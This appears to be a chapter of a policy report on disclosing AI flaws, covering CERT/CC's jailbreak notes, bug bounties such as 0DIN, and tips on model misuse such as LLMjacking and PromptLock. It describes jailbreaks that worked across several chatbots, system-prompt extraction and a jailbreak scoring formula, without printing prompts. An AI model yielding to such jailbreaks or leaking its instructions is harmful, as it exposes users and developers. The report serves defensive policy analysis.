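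Every chip affected by LeftoverLocals had a maker who could be told about the flaw and act on it. CERT/CC's staff had already asked how the process would work without such a maker. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) present the full thought experiment in which machine learning flaws receive CVE identifiers. They run it first for flaws in an algorithm, the mathematical procedure that trains a model, and then for flaws in a model object. A model object is one trained result, usually a versioned file that other people can download and build into their products.

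Their example of an algorithm flaw was a 2020 CERT/CC note, VU#425163, which warned that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent misjudge their inputs. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC gave the note no CVE identifier. For the model object, the researchers used a published experiment in which a pattern printed on a T-shirt hid its wearer from two well-known programs for detecting people in images. They named the imaginary identifier CVE-tee.

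Discovery would barely change, except that the many academics who had published more than 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014 would now count as vulnerability researchers. Deciding how many identifiers to assign would be harder. Under the CVE rules of the time, a faulty design got a single identifier if nobody could use it securely. Nobody knew a secure way to train with gradient descent, so one identifier would have covered an enormous range of products. Every released model, by contrast, would have had its own open identifier from its first day, because no known defence held up against an attacker who understood the defence. Spring and colleagues guessed that this would add at most several hundred identifiers a year. That guess now looks low, because people have since begun publishing adapted language models in large numbers.

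Severity scores make reports of AI flaws hard to triage. Security teams decide what to fix first partly by a flaw's rating on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and assumes a reasonable worst case. The researchers tried to score the gradient descent flaw. An attacker might exploit it easily over a network, without an account or any action by the victim. The damage could spread from the model to whatever the model controls, such as a car, which could crash. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidential data. The researchers suspected that the scoring system was at fault. An algorithm's worst case includes everything people might build with it, so almost any flaw in a popular algorithm will look catastrophic. Most model objects would also score above 9.0, and a team that receives hundreds of critical reports can't use the score to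 choose between them.

In the analysis stage, a security team first needs to know whether it has the vulnerable component. Companies already struggle to keep track of the software libraries in their products, and a vendor may refuse to reveal its choice of algorithm, considering it a trade secret. The team then needs to find a countermeasure. Only general advice was available for gradient descent, but the researchers could suggest specific measures for the T-shirt, such as requiring people on a site to wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. This difference is a good argument for attaching any identifiers to models.

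Spring and colleagues expected the gap between academics and security staff to be most obvious in coordination. Nobody owns gradient descent, and no list exists of the products that depend on it, so a coordinator wouldn't know whom to call. The academics would wonder why anyone was assigning a CVE identifier to something they had discussed in public for years. If they saw the identifier as a black mark, they might also stop releasing their models. Spring and colleagues still thought the two groups could learn to work together, because medical device makers had been through a similar process with security teams. That process had required regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration and help from the health sector's ISAC.

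The two groups also disclose flaws differently. Researchers who attack machine learning systems tended to publish without warning anyone, a practice the paper calls "zero notification". An attack on a widely used product could therefore appear online and receive an identifier overnight, before the vendor had heard of it. The paper describes a conflict over this as almost certain but does not predict how it would end.

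The last stage, response, depends on finding the flaw and having a fix to apply. Scanners usually recognise software by its version, and they cannot detect which algorithm trained a proprietary product. The lack of a fix is a problem because many organisations require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier. US rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities. People usually take this to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. If gradient descent had received an identifier, those agencies would have been expected to fix a flaw that nobody knew how to fix.

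The gradient descent flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier under a literal reading of the 2020 rules. Several CERT/CC analysts wanted instead to catalogue it as a type of weakness, as buffer overflows are, and keep CVE identifiers for particular products. The paper doesn't settle the matter. The analysts seem to have been right about algorithms, since an identifier mostly creates paperwork when it doesn't lead to a vendor or a patch.

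It is less clear when a flaw in a model counts as a vulnerability. Under the same rules, an issue counted as one whenever the product's owner considered it one, and a 2019 CVE identifier covers a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models. An AI company could classify flaws in its own model in the same way, but nobody has settled the question for the whole field. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) still call for clear standards on how to classify AI weaknesses and fit them into existing frameworks.

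### A response team for AI

Spring and colleagues had suggested a CSIRT for the open-source machine learning community, similar to the specialised teams for industrial control systems, to handle the extra reports. SEI started an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023, though it was intended for rather different clients. The team was fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

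Descriptions of AISIRT's remit vary somewhat. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the founding announcement, said the team would cover all sorts of AI systems, including "commerce and lifestyle platforms", but put critical infrastructure and defence first. At the 2024 RSA security conference, the team's leaders said it focused on systems that defence and national security organisations use. Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* reported that its sponsors were in the US Defense and Homeland Security Departments. AISIRT and CERT/CC take reports through the same form, so a finder doesn't have to work out which of them should handle a flaw.

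AISIRT counts three things as vulnerabilities: traditional software flaws, weaknesses specific to machine learning, and flaws that allow a combined attack on AI and ordinary systems. The team includes system administrators, network engineers, AI practitioners and threat-intelligence researchers, and its leader can explain technical findings to the people affected. It responds to incidents and also looks for vulnerabilities itself.

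McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, director of SEI's CERT division, presented the team's lessons at that conference after a little over six months of work. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and another was that they occur throughout a system, not only in the model. They considered existing security processes mature and thought these should evolve to support AI. That view is more confident than the 2020 thought experiment or *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI that relays the claim that AI security is where cybersecurity was thirty years ago. But the speakers also said that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not ready yet. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of AISIRT's structure would have to change.

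Neither the announcement nor the conference report gives a number of cases, so it is hard to know how much experience these lessons rest on. The speakers mentioned memory leaks in GPUs, which fits LeftoverLocals, a case which existing processes had handled well. A team whose early cases were similar would naturally conclude that AI flaws are ordinary security flaws.

The notes that CERT/CC published in early 2025 are more mixed. One covers a bug in PandasAI, a tool for questioning data in plain language, that let attackers run their own code. Another covers a bug in PyTorch Lightning, software for training models. Two others cover safeguard bypasses in chatbots, which are much further from CERT/CC's usual work. CERT/CC has written up only a small share of the AI flaws that exist. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities, and although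 a security vendor may define "AI-related" generously, even a fraction of that number would be far more than CERT/CC's total.

The complaint about tools has partly reversed since 2024, because AI now finds ordinary software bugs in large numbers. CERT/CC also has a clearer route for reports of AI flaws. Carnegie Mellon University says staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports that FLARE-AI sends to VINCE, and McIlvenny says the staff can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for those reports. The university also sees CERT/CC as a possible intermediary in supplying a planned federal clearinghouse.

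### Two bypasses and eight chatbots

The first of CERT/CC's two chatbot notes, from January 2025, described a jailbreak of one company's model, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and called it a vulnerability. The second, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April, involved several companies, which is the kind of case a coordinator mainly exists to handle. It covers two methods that two people had reported. Both were transferable flaws, since the first worked on eight companies' chatbots and the second on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time.

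| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | | |

CERT/CC's usual 45 days before publication would have ended on 20 April for the first five companies, and it waited slightly longer. X had much less time because CERT/CC notified it a month after the others and published on the same day for everybody. The note gives no reason for the late notification. It lists the chatbot Grok under X, the social network, although xAI developed it, so difficulty finding the right contact may have contributed. The note includes Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but doesn't list Microsoft as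 a vendor, so it is unclear whether anyone notified the company.

Only DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has a statement in the note. One of the reports apparently included text that looked like DeepSeek's internal settings. The company replied that the model had made this text up, so no information had leaked. It said it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

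The note then lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's description still names DeepSeek among the services on which it works. The company had disputed what kind of flaw it was but had not said that the bypass failed. The status field was designed for software, where a product either contains the faulty code or doesn't, so a disagreement about a word looks like a denial that the jailbreak works.

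The confusion is worse in the machine-readable version that CERT/CC publishes for security software. That format records only whether a vendor is known to be affected or known not to be. Six of the seven listed vendors had given no answer, so the file's product list has one entry, DeepSeek, marked as not affected. The accompanying text still includes all eight names, but a program that relied on the product list would find no vendor marked as affected by the jailbreak.

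It is also unclear what the companies fixed. According to the note, "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it doesn't name them, and the entries contain only the one statement. Some companies may have replied privately. If so, CERT/CC learned more than it published, and anyone who wants to know whether a particular chatbot changed has to try the jailbreak on it.

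The jailbreaks have no CVE identifier, and the note gives no reason. Spring and colleagues explain that CERT/CC's own VU numbers can cover vulnerabilities outside the CVE scheme. CERT/CC may have put these jailbreaks in that group. It would also have been hard to decide whether to issue one identifier, since the same method worked everywhere, or eight, since each company had to change its own service.

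Some things went better than CERT/CC's researchers had feared in their thought experiment. The companies behind the big chatbots are few and easy to name, so there was somebody to notify. The finders went through a coordinator, and the note appeared seven weeks after the first notifications, so the academic habit of publishing without warning did not cause a problem. Response was still difficult, but in a different way. The 2020 paper described operators who would search their own systems for a flawed model and find no patch, whereas users of the chatbots depended entirely on the companies for a fix.

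### What a coordinator can do about a chatbot

The 2025 case suggests that CERT/CC already does part of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a new clearinghouse. It accepted jailbreaks from outsiders, told several competing companies about them, withheld the information for a limited time and credited the finders by name. The two finders did not have to approach every company separately. CERT/CC did not do the other things on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's list. In its note, it called the jailbreaks "low severity on their own" without using a published scale, and gave no dates for any fix.

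CERT/CC can reach so many companies only if they trust it. It doesn't sell a chatbot and has no obvious reason to favour one company's account over another's, but it is less independent of the US government. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), sponsors its notes, and the machine-readable file gives the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA". A foreign company might reasonably worry about who else reads its case, though the only company whose answer appears in the note is DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

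CERT/CC can't make a company reply, and it can't easily check what a company tells it. Anyone can test a GPU they own, as Trail of Bits did, but a chatbot runs on the company's systems. CERT/CC's staff can try a jailbreak on a public chatbot, but if it fails, they may not know whether the company fixed the flaw, replaced the model or the attempt failed by chance. The April note names services such as ChatGPT and Claude without model versions, so nobody can now reconstruct exactly what the finders tested. Access like METR's at Anthropic would help, but companies choose whether to grant it.

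CERT/CC puts pressure on companies mainly by publishing flaws. When a software vendor misses the deadline, its customers learn that they are exposed and attackers learn where to look. The April note put much less pressure on the chatbot companies because it described each method in general terms and left out the exact prompts. The only consequence for a company that ignored the whole process was a line recording that CERT/CC had received no statement, and six companies accepted that. CERT/CC could press harder by publishing a working prompt, but any harm from the chatbot's output would then fall on other people rather than on the company that failed to respond.

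## Companies that collect AI flaws and sell protection against them

CERT/CC credits finders but doesn't pay them, and AI companies pay for only a few kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its Safety Bug Bounty and buys them mainly through its biology programme. A finder whose jailbreak doesn't qualify for these programmes can try to sell it to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla announced its bug bounty for flaws in language models, the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* (2024).

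0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models and, according to its *About Us* page, turns them into security products. That gives it a conflict of interest that CERT/CC doesn't have, because protection sells better when flaws look alarming and remain unfixed. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has run a similar business in the software industry since 2005, and its rules show how an intermediary can control that conflict.

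### What 0DIN buys

Under its terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, 0DIN accepts flaws in widely used models and applications, whoever makes them. A model flaw must lie in the model itself, not in the software around it. An application flaw must start with a prompt injection and let the attacker read, change or run something without permission.

The finder can first send 0DIN a short summary that leaves out the details. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and gives a likely price range. If the finder then sends the full report, 0DIN tries to confirm it within two weeks. If the two sides sign a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days. The early quote appeals to finders who are used to automated replies from AI companies.

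The finder accepts some restrictions in return. She can stay anonymous in public, but 0DIN must see her passport or a similar document before it pays. It wants flaws that nobody has reported, so she may lose the bounty if she warns the developer first. Once she signs, she has to keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes.

Prices depend heavily on the type of flaw. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered $15,000 for extracting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It listed $100 for extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model, but marked that bounty "N/A" for every model on the list. Other 0DIN pages list higher amounts. The October terms allow some jailbreaks a "high" severity rating, worth up to $5,000, and 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* puts system-prompt extraction in the $2,500 tier. All bounties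 are discretionary, so the quote is a better guide for a finder than any of these pages.

### How it scores a jailbreak

0DIN has a public formula for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 10, which it explains in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

Score = 2.5V + 1.5M + 3R + 3F

Each variable runs from 0 to 1. V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. R, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects it works on. F, for fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% output quality, scores 6.95.

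The weights can give oddly similar scores to a jailbreak that one vendor could fix alone and a jailbreak that needs action from six. If 0DIN tests fifteen models from six vendors, a jailbreak that produces perfect output on every subject but works on only one model scores about 6.5. A jailbreak that produces perfect output on all fifteen models but cannot be adapted to other subjects scores 7.0.

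Still, the formula gives explicit credit for flaws that transfer between models, which a single developer has little reason to measure. It has no term for whether the output helps an attacker do anything new, so a jailbreak that extracts accurate information already in textbooks could score well on it and get a 0 on Anthropic's cyber scale. A finder can calculate the score herself, which she can't do with Anthropic's private biology rubric, but the score doesn't tell her the price.

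0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, because it considers those "too willing to bypass content policies." This makes sense for a buyer that doesn't want to pay for easy finds, but it gives finders the least reason to examine the models that 0DIN considers weakest.

### The software precedent

The security company TippingPoint launched ZDI, which now belongs to Trend Micro. *Adventures in Disclosure* (Childs, 2023) is an insider's account of the business. ZDI buys flaws from independent researchers and pays them before it contacts the vendor. It takes no money from other vendors for its standard programme. Trend Micro earns its return by using the information to build filters for its own security products. These filters block attempts to exploit a flaw while customers wait for a patch.

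The two intermediaries handle a purchased flaw as follows, according to 0DIN's terms and Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*.

| Step | 0DIN, flaw in a model | 0DIN, flaw in an application | ZDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message to the vendor | An overview, after the finder signs; full report if the vendor asks | Same | Details of the flaw |
| Vendor cannot be reached | No rule given | Three attempts in two weeks, then publication within 30 days | Possible publication 15 business days after first contact |
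| Vendor responds | Publication once 0DIN decides the flaw no longer matters on mainstream models | Up to 120 days to fix it | 120 days to fix it, with rare extensions |
| Vendor's patch is faulty | No rule given | No rule given | A new deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days |

0DIN handles flaws in applications much as ZDI does, but it sets no deadline for flaws in models. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models could stay secret until the slowest company deals with it, and the finder would have to stay quiet until then.

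ZDI's history shows how long vendors can leave flaws unfixed without a deadline. When ZDI introduced a six-month patching deadline, CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline* reported that ZDI had about 120 flaws that vendors hadn't fixed, some for as long as three years. ZDI has since shortened the deadline to 120 days. Childs recalls cases in which ZDI told a vendor it would publish on Friday and a patch appeared on Wednesday. This is ZDI's own account of its success, but it matches what happened when Johnny Yu published the Delinea flaw.

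The deadline constrains the vendor more than it constrains ZDI. Zero Day Initiative (2025) published an advisory on a flaw in Mozilla's software on 29 July 2025, more than 17 months after reporting the flaw. Mozilla's advisory has a 2024 number, so users probably had the fix long before ZDI published. Childs complains that vendors sometimes release a patch without telling ZDI, which may have happened here.

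The same deadline may not suit jailbreaks, because a model may never get a complete fix and publishing a working prompt would put other people at risk. But ZDI also puts pressure on vendors without releasing technical details, by publicly listing each upcoming advisory with the vendor's name and the date ZDI notified it. 0DIN could list a jailbreak the same way on the day it contacts the developer, and keep the prompt secret for as long as necessary.

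### What paying customers see, and when

Before publication, ZDI gives its customers encrypted filters with only a generic description. Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions* explains that customers cannot tell from this description what the flaw is. ZDI may send the filters on the day it notifies the vendor, so customers get early protection without the information they would need to attack somebody else.

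0DIN's threat feed includes the prompts that worked, the models' responses, and detection rules for spotting similar attacks. Only customers on its paid Team and Enterprise plans can see the prompts and responses. Free users see summary data and can download sets of automated tests, which presumably contain some working attacks too. Paying customers can also browse leaked system prompts from other companies' products, sorted by vendor. This seems to protect only the companies whose prompts leaked, and they would have to subscribe to learn about the leak.

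People without a paid plan usually get a summary. 0DIN releases a public dataset every week, but Thal (2026), in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, says most records contain only the type of flaw, the model, the finder and a description of the risk. A small, vetted set of records includes the full prompts.

When 0DIN launched the feed, its head, Marco Figueroa, wrote that a jailbreak would appear there "within hours" of validation by 0DIN's internal researchers (Figueroa (2025), in *ODIN Product Launch*). Under the current terms, 0DIN contacts the developer only after it has validated the report and signed a contract with the finder. If 0DIN still works as Figueroa described, subscribers could see a working jailbreak before the developer knows about it.

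0DIN may have changed this since 2025. 0DIN's *Reports*, part of its 2026 documentation, describes the feed as a catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, but "disclosed" could mean to the developer, to subscribers or to the public. Users can filter the reports by publication status, which suggests that some are not public yet. The catalogue shows each report's release date, but has no column for the date 0DIN told the developer. The bounty terms give Mozilla permission to use every submission, but don't mention the feed.

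VulnCheck may also give its customers the details of a conventional software vulnerability while the vendor is still working on a patch. Customers have a reasonable case for wanting early details. A bank that runs a support chatbot on another company's model, for example, can't retrain the model and needs to know whether an attack works on its own version. 0DIN could meet much of that need with ZDI's approach, by running the tests for the bank and supplying a detection tool without showing anyone the prompt. That would reduce the risk of a leak, which rises with every subscriber who can see the prompt.

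### Huntr, and firms that find flaws themselves

Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source AI software, avoids many of these difficulties because it deals with code. Protect AI, which sells AI security products, bought Huntr and narrowed the platform's focus to AI. At the time of the purchase, which Huntr dates to August 2023, the platform was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE identifiers.

Under Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as of September 2025, a report goes privately to the maintainers of the affected project. If they confirm it, the finder earns a bounty and the flaw gets a CVE identifier where one applies. Whoever fixes the flaw can also earn a bounty. If the maintainers don't reply, Huntr's staff assess the report within 45 days. Huntr publishes the report 90 days after it arrives, unless the maintainers ask for a reasonable extension.

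Huntr's payment for fixes is sensible because many maintainers are volunteers. 0DIN has no equivalent, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to retrain a model for a few hundred dollars. Huntr can also check reports much more easily. It accepts only flaws that finders demonstrate on a copy of the software they run themselves, so its staff can install the same version and repeat the test. Its rules would exclude a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot.

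Other security firms employ researchers to find flaws instead of buying flaws from outsiders. HiddenLayer, which sells software for protecting AI models, publishes flaws its own researchers discover. Trail of Bits did the same with LeftoverLocals, the chip flaw that CERT/CC handled.

A firm that publishes its own research has not paid a bounty that it must earn back from subscribers, but it still wants publicity. Being credited with finding a flaw in every major chatbot is good advertising. Trail of Bits got that publicity while leaving much of the coordination to an organization that sells nothing. A firm that contacts the developers itself also chooses when to publish and how dramatic to make the announcement.

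### Who gains when a flaw stays open

A filter or test for a particular jailbreak loses most of its value once every developer has fixed the problem, so both 0DIN and ZDI earn more from flaws that stay unfixed for longer. ZDI openly sells customers protection before patches arrive and lists this among its main aims, but its deadlines limit how much it can gain from delay. 0DIN, by contrast, decides for itself when a model flaw no longer matters.

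0DIN's advertising shows how companies that sell protection can exaggerate threats. Its home page displays an alert about models that leak their system prompts. According to the alert, 127 researchers flagged the threat in one week, its success rate rose from 31% to 48%, and "your GPT and Gemini models are exposed" (0DIN). The alert may be a product mock-up rather than a real warning. Either way, 0DIN was telling potential customers to worry about a type of flaw for which it offered finders at most $100 on its price list.

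Price is an imperfect measure of danger. A flaw that many people can find will be cheap to buy even if it does damage, and the home page's example includes a leaked password. None of this is evidence that 0DIN has delayed telling a developer in order to please subscribers, but outsiders can't easily check. Dates for each case would settle most of the question. ZDI's advisory on the Mozilla flaw gives the dates when ZDI reported and published it, so anyone can see how long the case took.

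### What the money brings in

The usual defence of paying for flaws is that finders would otherwise sell them to criminals or post them online. Longpre and colleagues provide some support for the second claim, finding that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes posted irresponsibly. They blame this partly on reporting channels that are hard to find. 0DIN gives finders a place to report flaws and a reason not to publish them in the meantime.

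By their own figures, ZDI has attracted more than 19,000 outside researchers and 0DIN more than 3,500, one of whom has made 156 submissions. This shows that people respond to money, but not what they would have done without it. Some would presumably have reported their findings to the developer for free.

The claim about criminals is weaker at 0DIN's prices. A person willing to sell a dangerous jailbreak on the black market is unlikely to accept $1,000 for it. OpenAI could pay up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, if it accepted the finder into its programme. 0DIN's bounties seem better suited to people who would otherwise have posted a clever but modest jailbreak for attention, and who are happy with a few hundred dollars and a place on the leaderboard.

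Paying for reports also attracts bad ones. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through Huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded." Most reports it receives from any source now involve a language model, but Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* describes Huntr's as especially sloppy. The foundation, which pays no bounties itself, told Huntr about the decision and got no response. Google froze part of its open-source bounty for a similar reason, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

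An intermediary can filter out some of this noise. ZDI reproduces every flaw before it contacts the vendor, and 0DIN validates reports before it pays, so a developer should receive fewer false alarms from them than from the public. Subscriptions help to pay for this work. Mozilla has also had to limit its own reviewing. Its *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* stopped taking new submissions on 11 September 2026 and is due to reopen in early 2027, although finders can still report critical flaws. 0DIN, which builds products from the reports it receives, stayed open.

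## Threat-intelligence reports that a model is being misused

0DIN, CERT/CC and the AI companies' own inboxes take reports of flaws. A security analyst may instead find that somebody is already using a model to write phishing emails or run a propaganda campaign. The model may be working as its developer intended, because a request to translate a technical paper looks the same whether it comes from a student or a spy. The developer needs to know who the user is, and sometimes only an outsider who has followed that user for years can identify them.

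### What a tip contains

An AI developer can see what its users type but usually can't see what they do with the answers. Outside analysts see the phishing email when it arrives, the server that sent it, or the malware on a victim's computer. How much a developer can do with a tip depends on which of these the analyst shares.

The most direct evidence is something that identifies an account, such as an email address or an API key (the string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model). The developer can look up the account, check what else it has been used for, and close it. If the key was stolen, the account belongs to a victim, so it makes more sense to cancel the key and warn the customer.

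A developer can compare the network addresses of an attacker's servers with its login records. A match is only a clue, because many people may share an address and attackers can easily change theirs. The operators of two propaganda campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real address.

A malware sample can show which AI model the malware uses, and it may contain an API key that the model's developer can trace to an account. Analysts often publish only the file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies exact copies. Antivirus companies can use the hash, but an AI developer can learn almost nothing from it and needs the file itself.

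Prompts found inside malware are more specific, so the model's developer can search its records for the same text and set its filters to catch it in future. But it may not have kept those records. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access, the company explains that its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses, stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It stores none for customers it has allowed to turn off abuse monitoring. These limits protect customers' privacy, but if a tip arrives six weeks after an attack, the company may have no records left to search.

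### Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024

The practice became public on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published reports on the same five state-linked groups. According to *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft's analysts tracked more than 300 groups of attackers. They saw activity on infrastructure they already associated with the five groups and told OpenAI, which looked for signs of the groups on its own platform.

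Microsoft had acted against one of the five, the North Korean group Emerald Sleet, before ChatGPT existed. It went to court against the group in December 2019 and seized 50 of its web domains, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. OpenAI could hardly have built up the same knowledge by itself.

Many of the groups' requests were mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, mainly researched satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet looked for defence experts and drafted text it could use in phishing. Two Chinese groups translated papers and debugged code, and an Iranian group wanted help with phishing and hiding malware. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified. Neither company had seen a new kind of attack, and OpenAI thought its early-2024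 models offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities".

Microsoft was only partly an outsider, because it had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. A small security firm with the same evidence might have waited much longer for an answer.

On the same day, Microsoft promised to extend the practice to other companies. If it finds that a group it tracks is using another provider's AI, it will promptly notify the provider and share relevant data. The provider can then verify the finding and act under its own policies.

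The verification matters because people can use false reports to harm others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that colleagues had provoked a dissident into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but it found that X had restricted the dissident's account. An AI company that closed accounts based only on a tip could be manipulated in the same way.

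Neither company gave the date of Microsoft's first tip or the number of accounts that OpenAI closed. Microsoft says one Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, used language models throughout 2023. OpenAI may have closed that group's accounts during that year or may have taken a year to find them.

### Stolen access for resale

On 6 May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig reported that thieves seeking access to AI models had stolen a cloud customer's credentials (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking*). The thieves were checking whether such credentials worked on ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They apparently planned to sell the access to other criminals while the customer paid the bill.

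Brucato estimated that this bill could reach $46,080 a day in the worst case. The estimate assumes that a thief uses Anthropic's Claude 2 at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) a minute in each of four regions. At an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, each region would cost $8 a minute. A thief who wanted to stay unnoticed would presumably spend less.

Brucato published four of the attackers' network addresses and a rule for detecting the activity, but he doesn't mention telling any of the ten services first. Publishing this information let every cloud customer check its own records, but it also alerted the attackers that they had been detected. In September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that such attacks had increased over the previous four months.

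In late July 2024, about twelve weeks after Brucato's post, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate forbidden images, and its investigators found that the keys were stolen. Microsoft's complaint and Brucato's post mention the same freely available software for pooling access, so the post could have served as an early warning. The overlap doesn't show that the same people were involved. Microsoft presents the discovery as its own.

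Cancelling stolen keys only partly solved the problem, because the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, could steal more. Some members built the tools, others sold access, and customers used it to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website that was central to the business. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

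After the court made the lawsuit public, Microsoft's lawyers received emailed tips about the network, including several from suspected members who blamed each other, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Other people posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online. Anyone who reports a criminal group under their own name runs a similar risk, so developers have good reason to offer tipsters anonymity.

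Storm-2139 also went after other companies' services, and teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google as apparent targets. Ten months before the lawsuit, Microsoft had promised to notify other providers in such cases, but it didn't say in its announcement about Storm-2139 whether it had done so. Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries, and Tech Edition (2025) reported in October that the company had referred it to the authorities.

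### Ransomware from a university

On 25 August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found a piece of ransomware on VirusTotal, a public site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. This program, which ESET named PromptLock, contained prompts that told a language model to write the harmful code while the program was running.

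ESET (2025) announced "the first AI-powered ransomware" in a press release on 27 August and said it considered the program a proof of concept. The next day, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, relayed the news in *PromptLock* (2025), including ESET's view that nobody had put the program to real use yet.

The program came from New York University, where a team had built it to find out whether such an attack was feasible. Md Raz, a doctoral student on the team, explained in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* claims that ESET learned of the program's origin two days after announcing the discovery. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) carries a correction dated 3 September, a week after the press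 release.

ESET's technical analysis of PromptLock was sound, and the company guessed correctly that the program was a proof of concept. But it could not tell who had written the program or why, only that somebody in the United States had uploaded the file. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* describes analysts mistaking the prototype for real malware, which is a little unfair to ESET's text but a reasonable description of its headline. ESET still maintains that PromptLock is the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is true only if "ransomware" includes a program that was never used to extort anyone and, according to the university, doesn't work outside a laboratory.

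The NYU team could have avoided most of the confusion by putting its name and a contact address in the file. Criminals could add a false label too, but ESET would have had someone to contact before it published. Raz did not mind the attention and called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got defenders talking about the threat.

If the team had used a model on a company's servers, a tip from ESET could have led the company to close a research account. But PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so there was no account to close. OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts that people type into their own copies, and it can't take the copies back. The most it could have done with a tip was test the prompts on its next release. Closing accounts also doesn't help when a developer's own models cause the harm, as in the July 2026 intrusion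 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

For an open-weight model, antivirus companies can do more with the evidence than the model's developer can. ESET published hashes of seven PromptLock samples for Windows and Linux. CyberScoop reported Raz's point that the model writes different code each time, which makes attacks harder to track. But defenders can look for the prompts stored inside the program, which stay the same until its author edits them.

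### What developers published in 2026

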